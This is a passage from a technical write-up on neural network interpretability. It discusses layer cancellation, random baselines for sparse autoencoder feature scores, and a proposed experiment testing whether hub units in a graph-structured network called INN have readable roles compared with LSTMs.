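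Layers also counteract each other in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to a model's internal state. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity between these contributions was about −0.2 and could be as low as −0.4. For two contributions of equal length, −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. Layers also cancelled more when the previous layer had written more. So even an exact description of what one layer writes can overstate how much of it reaches the output.

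INN's design makes compensation fairly easy to measure. Its output is a matrix *W* times the average of the 32 units, so unit *i*'s direct contribution to the scores of the next characters is

$$\frac{1}{32}\,W h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's final state. We can calculate this for every unit before and after disabling one of them and see which others changed. Removing units in pairs would also expose backups. If removing either of two units costs 0.01 bits per character but removing both costs 0.15, each probably covers for the other. With 32 units there are only 496 pairs to try.

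### Interpretability scores from random components

Even after a unit passes these tests, a high score for a label such as "active at the start of a word" means little until we know what score a random unit would get. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows how high a random unit can score.

In the automated test, as in the one for the sparsely active transformer, a language model uses a description of an autoencoder feature to predict which passages activate it. Guessing scores 0.5. Features from a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, compared with about 0.87 for features from an autoencoder whose output directions had to stay close to random starting directions. The restricted autoencoder's margin over guessing was therefore more than 90 per cent of the fully trained one's.

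The "close to random" setup still allowed some learning, though. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could be new. Training could also freely change the part that decides when a feature is active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze that part at random values, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. The comparison therefore shows that a score of 0.9 is weak evidence that training found the right features, but not that trained features are meaningless.

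An experiment on artificial data supports this. The data contained 3,200 known features, some of which occurred much more often than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data.

INN's units could also fit their labels well without having learned the roles those labels describe. Text8 has only 27 symbols, so even an untrained unit may respond more strongly to spaces than to letters. If we try 100 labels on each of 32 units, we make 3,200 comparisons, and about 160 will pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance.

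### A test of INN

To test INN's individual units, which Salomon did not do, one could combine the methods above as follows:

1. Train INN from ten random seeds and keep a copy of each network from before training. Train ten LSTMs on the same text and stop each when its loss matches INN's. The LSTM is the obvious layered network to use, since its score in Salomon's paper is the closest to INN's.
2. On one half of the validation text, record the attention tables for each round, both overall and for different kinds of character, such as vowels and the first letters of words. Identify the hubs with Salomon's threshold.
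3. Using only these tables, write down which kinds of character the network will predict worse if each unit's message is wrong.
4. On the other half of the text, swap each unit's messages with its messages from other passages, and record the extra loss for each kind of character. Repeat this for the hubs as a group and for random groups of the same size.
5. Apply the same procedure to the LSTMs, with the same number of hours for making predictions.

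The swaps should change only what a unit sends to the others and leave its own state unchanged. Otherwise the test will mix the unit's role in the graph with its share of the final average.

A network with three hubs has 3,654 possible comparison sets of three other units, and testing a few hundred would be enough. Because the hubs together receive at least 14 per cent of all attention, while three average units receive 9 per cent, a second control should interfere with random links that carry the same total attention as the hubs' links, as in the spiking simulation. Using ten seeds would also make chance results easier to recognise. If hubs were no different from other units, interfering with them would do more damage than interfering with the median random set in all ten networks only about once in 1,000 tries.

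The untrained copies show how many hubs exist before training, which makes them a better baseline than a null model with random offsets. They also show how well labels score when the network has learned nothing. They are less useful for measuring damage, because a network that already performs at chance can't get much worse. For those copies, one could measure how much the output probabilities change.

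An LSTM with three layers of 512 neurons has 1,536 neurons, so a fair comparison requires grouping them into larger units. One could cluster the neurons by their connections into 32 groups of about 48 and tabulate how strongly the groups affect one another on each kind of character. The groups' raw damage may not be comparable with that of INN's units, but the accuracy of the predictions can still be compared.

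To score the predictions, someone who doesn't know which unit each one belongs to could try to match the 32 predictions to the 32 measured patterns of damage. Random matching gets one right on average, and five or more right only about once in 270 tries. If the same person does equally well with predictions made from the untrained copies' tables, the trained graph has not improved the predictions.

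| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Many correct matches for INN in most seeds, and clearly fewer for the LSTMs | Salomon's claim that the graph makes roles visible |
| Equally many correct matches for both | The rival view that layered networks can be read just as well |
| Swapping hubs' messages does more damage than either control, but matches are near chance | Received attention shows which units matter, but not what they do |
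| Deleting hubs' messages does damage, but swapping them does not | Hubs supply something constant |
| Untrained copies have as many hubs, equally strong | Hubs are not evidence of learned organisation |

If the matches are near chance for both networks, INN's units might still have roles, but the graph would not have made them easier to find.
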